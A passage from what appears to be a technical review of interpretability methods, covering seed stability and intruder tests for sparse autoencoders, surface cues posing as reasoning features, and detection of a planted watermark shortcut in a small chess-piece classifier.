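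A scoring procedure can also reject good latents. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SAEs trained on Boltz-1, a network that predicts protein structure. They used an intruder test, in which a language model sees five stretches of protein and has to pick the one on which the latent is not active. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. They first tried the test on 20 cases with a known answer, one for each amino acid. The language model's accuracy was 17% when it could write only 16 tokens and 97% when it could write 512. Without these known cases, the 16-token limit could have made every latent look meaningless.

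Even with the longer answers, the test mostly detected whether a latent preferred one amino acid, and gave little information about whether it represented structure or function. Over 5,640 trials on real latents, the language model was right 34.3% of the time, while a simple rule that compared only the amino acids at the highlighted positions was right 36.3%. Of the 17 latents that passed with the language model as judge, 16 also passed with the rule.

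### The random seed

An SAE starts training from random values set by a number called the seed. If its directions belong to the network, training with another seed should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on the same layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their latents. SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs did. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way to break down activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

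Agreement depends heavily on how it is measured. In Nelson and colleagues' experiments on real models, for example, the directions of TopK SAEs agreed much more closely than the sets of latents active on a given input.

A latent's failure to recur in another run is weak evidence that it is an artefact. Suppose a layer represents 10,000 concepts and each SAE finds a random 5,000 of them. Two runs would then share only about half their latents, even though every latent was correct. Runs can also divide the same concept into different narrower ones.

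Agreement between runs is also weak evidence if the method leaves them little room to differ. PCA returns the same directions every time, whether or not they correspond to concepts. UIBE, CBE and EDDP have a milder form of this problem, because they always start from the neuron axes. Doumanoglou and colleagues (2025) write that the augmented Lagrangian "avoids local optima" on their synthetic data, so the starting point can evidently affect the result. Neither the UIBE nor the EDDP paper reports how closely repeated runs agree on a real network. A more informative comparison would start each run from a different random rotation.

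### Stability by restriction

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) developed *Archetypal SAE* for vision models as a remedy for unstable dictionaries. Each decoder direction must be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. This ties the dictionary to the data, which limits how much it can differ between runs. A relaxed version allows small deviations from the averages.

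The restriction can also exclude correct directions. Suppose "car" adds (1, 0) to an embedding, "wheel" adds (0, 1), and wheels appear only on cars. All the patches then lie at (1, 0) or (1, 1), and every weighted average of them lies on the line segment between these points. The segment doesn't include the true "wheel" direction, (0, 1), and its nearest point is (1, 1), which mixes car with wheel, much like an absorbed latent. Two archetypal SAEs could both learn this same mixture. The relaxed version helps only if it allows a large enough deviation from these averages.

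### Whether stable latents are more meaningful

Jedryszek and Crook asked whether stability across seeds could at least identify the latents most worth studying. They compared three SAEs, each with 2,048 latents, for the same 384-dimensional Boltz-1 layer. They matched each latent from one SAE with a latent from each of the others, and defined its stability as the average cosine similarity of these matches. They called a latent stable if it scored at least 0.5. Random directions would score up to about 0.19, because each latent has about 2,000 possible partners.

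They tested 141 latents and counted a latent as interpretable if the language model found the intruder in at least half the trials.

| | Latents | Passed the intruder test |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 17 | 9 (53%) |
| Not stable | 124 | 8 (6.5%) |

Much of this large difference seems to come from amino-acid identity. The researchers also picked the latent that best matched each known concept on a list, in 21 layers. The best latents for single amino acids recurred across seeds 56% of the time, compared with 16% for secondary-structure elements and 15% for functional sites. Over all these concepts, a latent's stability had a correlation of 0.51 with how well it matched its concept, but within a single type of concept the correlation was only 0.09 to 0.19.

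A simpler measure also did better than stability. For each latent, Jedryszek and Crook calculated the share of its active positions occupied by the amino acid most common among them. Of the top 17 latents on this measure, 12 passed the intruder test, compared with 9 for stability. The measure also needs only one SAE. They thought of it after looking at the same 141 latents, so its advantage may be smaller on new ones.

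Another weakness is that all 141 latents came from a band of low activation frequency, which the researchers chose after an earlier sampling plan had found no effect. The published p-value of 8 × 10⁻⁶ is not adjusted for that choice. A separate analysis without a language model gives the result some support. It excluded amino-acid identity and covered 4,881 latents in the same frequency band across 21 layers. Stable latents were about twice as likely as the average latent in the band to match a known concept.

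Five of the most specific latents had stabilities of only 0.21 to 0.41, so the cut-off would have removed them. Four responded to zinc-binding sites in proteins, and the fifth to a histidine in the HRD motif, a short sequence that occurs in kinases. Among histidines and cysteines, the zinc latents favoured annotated zinc sites by a factor of 6 to 13. The histidine latent was active on nine of the 23 HRD motifs in the data and, in proteins containing the motif, on no other histidine. It is therefore reasonable to use stability to decide which latents to examine first, but not to discard the rest.

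### Surface cues

A latent can come from a trained network, recur across seeds and still represent something simpler than its label. Researchers often look for "reasoning" latents in language models by comparing texts that work through a problem with texts that do not. But the reasoning texts also contain more words like "wait" and "therefore", so a latent for the word "wait" would separate the two sets well. Strengthening that latent could make the model write "wait" more often, which might look like more careful reasoning.

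Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested for this in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they selected the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the two kinds of text. They found the words and short phrases on which each latent was most active and inserted a few of them into texts without reasoning. In one version, they inserted three words, either at the start of the text or spread through it. In others, they inserted two word pairs or one three-word phrase, or included the words that usually came before the inserted ones.

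Between 45% and 90% of the candidate latents became active after such insertions, depending on the combination. Ma and colleagues measured the rise in activation in units of standard deviation, and counted 0.8 or more as a large effect and less than 0.2 as negligible. They classified each latent by its strongest response to any type of insertion, which raises the rates somewhat, but many of these latents clearly became active without any reasoning in the text.

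For the remaining latents, a language model searched for counterexamples, both texts without reasoning that activated the latent and paraphrases of reasoning texts that kept the meaning but no longer activated it. No latent passed all the tests. In a small experiment, strengthening the candidate latents barely changed the models' benchmark results.

The standard is strict, because a determined search might find counterexamples for almost any latent. Running the same search on latents with undisputed meanings would show how hard the test is to pass. The tests also cover only single latents, so the model could still represent reasoning through many latents together. The insertion results are harder to dismiss because they don't depend on a search or an agreed definition of reasoning.

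### Why sparsity favours simple cues

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this outcome. They model the activation for a reasoning text as

h = a v_1 + b g.

The direction v_1 represents a cue shared by every such text, such as the word "wait". The vector g represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning. It is Gaussian with mean 0, spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, and its squared length averages 1. All k directions are perpendicular to one another and already in the dictionary, so the outcome doesn't depend on whether training finds them.

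An L1 penalty with weight λ then shrinks every coefficient by λ/2 and sets those smaller than λ/2 to 0. Suppose a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4. The cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.8, so it keeps 64% of its energy (its squared size). The variable part has the same total energy, but this is spread over many coefficients, and when k is large most of them are below 0.2 and become 0.

| Directions in the variable part | Typical size of each coefficient | Energy kept, variable part | Energy kept, cue |
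|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% | 64% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 15% | 64% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.2% | 64% |

The theorem shows that the expected energy remaining from the variable part is at most b² × 2φ(u)/u, where φ is the standard normal density and u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b). For a fixed penalty, this bound falls exponentially as the number of directions grows. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK. This effect differs from absorption because the dictionary is perfect and nothing competes with the cue.

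However, part of the conclusion is built into the model. The variable part has mean 0, so the theory assumes that pieces of reasoning share no direction except the cue. If they shared another direction, it would survive the penalty just as the cue does. The theorem explains how a cue can dominate when the rest of a behaviour has no shared direction, but experiments are needed to test whether reasoning in a real network meets that condition.

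The same problem can arise in vision. A detector labelled "bedroom" may respond to a particular kind of headboard, which varies much less between photographs than bedrooms do. The theorem does not cover UIBE or EDDP, which use a sigmoid and an entropy term instead of an L1 penalty. But these methods reward confident outputs and wide margins, and both are easy to achieve with a cue that always looks the same.

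### A planted concept

If researchers plant a concept in the training data, they know what a method should find. Doumanoglou and colleagues (2025) used 210 small images of chess pieces and trained a network with five convolutional layers to distinguish bishops, knights and rooks. They wrote the word "rook" in the top left corner of half the rook images in the training set. The network learned to rely on the word. It classified 93% of unmarked test images correctly, but when every test image had the word on it, the network classified every piece as a rook and its accuracy fell to 34%, the share of test images that showed rooks.

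They then applied EDDP to the last convolutional layer, which has 16 channels and a 2-by-2 grid. One of the six detectors found the watermark, with an IoU of 0.85. Its signal vector had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with an encoding direction computed from the known labels. The two estimates use different formulas, so their agreement is informative. Adding the signal vector to the activations consistently raised the probability of "rook" and lowered the probabilities of the other two classes.

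To remove the watermark, they changed each patch embedding x to

x' = ReLU(x − m k ŝ),

where ŝ is the signal vector and m is the detector's output, so patches without a watermark should hardly change. They chose k so that the detector's reading fell to its average on patches without the watermark. The network itself needed no retraining.

| Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
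| Without watermark | 93% | 92% |
| With watermark | 34% | 65% |

The control replaced the signal vector with each of ten random directions and kept k the same. Nine of them changed nothing, and the tenth raised accuracy by 15 percentage points. The detector's own decoding direction did not help, which supports EDDP's distinction between decoding and encoding directions.

This is good evidence that EDDP found a direction the network used, but the correction was incomplete. Accuracy on watermarked images remained far below the 92% on unmarked ones. The gain was about 19 or 20 of the roughly 63 test images. The correction also reduced the network's accuracy on unmarked rooks from 92% to 82%, perhaps because the detector accepted some patches without a watermark.

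The researchers also knew about the watermark in advance. They report that six detectors were enough to find it, but give no results for other numbers, and they identified the right detector by looking at the regions it accepted. They set several of EDDP's limits more loosely than in their experiments on larger networks. Someone looking for an unknown flaw would have to choose the number of detectors and the limits without knowing what the flaw was, and then notice that one of the detectors was suspicious.

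The watermark is also an easy concept to find because it is always the same word in the same corner. According to Ma and colleagues' theory, this kind of fixed cue should survive a sparsity penalty. The paper does not test whether a single neuron or a PCA direction would have found the watermark too. A harder test would vary the watermark's font, colour and position, fix all the settings beforehand, and compare EDDP with these baselines.

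### Controls for each method

Researchers have run many more of these tests on SAEs than on the other methods, partly because far more of them use SAEs. The poor results in the last column are therefore not evidence that UIBE, CBE or EDDP would do better.

| Control | UIBE | CBE | EDDP | SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Not reported | None found | Not reported | Yes; automated scores often similar to those for trained networks |
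| Random directions, scored for interpretability | Indirect, through Network Dissection's rotation | None found | Not reported; PCA and neurons as baselines | Yes; partly random SAEs score almost as well |
| Random directions, tested for influence | Not reported | None found | Yes; shuffled-label vectors on real networks, ten random directions for the watermark | Yes; partly random SAEs edit behaviour almost as well |
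| Repeated runs with different seeds | Not reported | None found | Not reported | Yes; agreement is partial and depends on the measure |
| Insertion of surface cues | Not reported | None found | Not reported | Yes; 45% to 90% of "reasoning" candidates respond |
| Known or planted concept | Not reported | None found | Yes; synthetic data and one watermark, both successful | Yes; toy data, with success only under favourable conditions |
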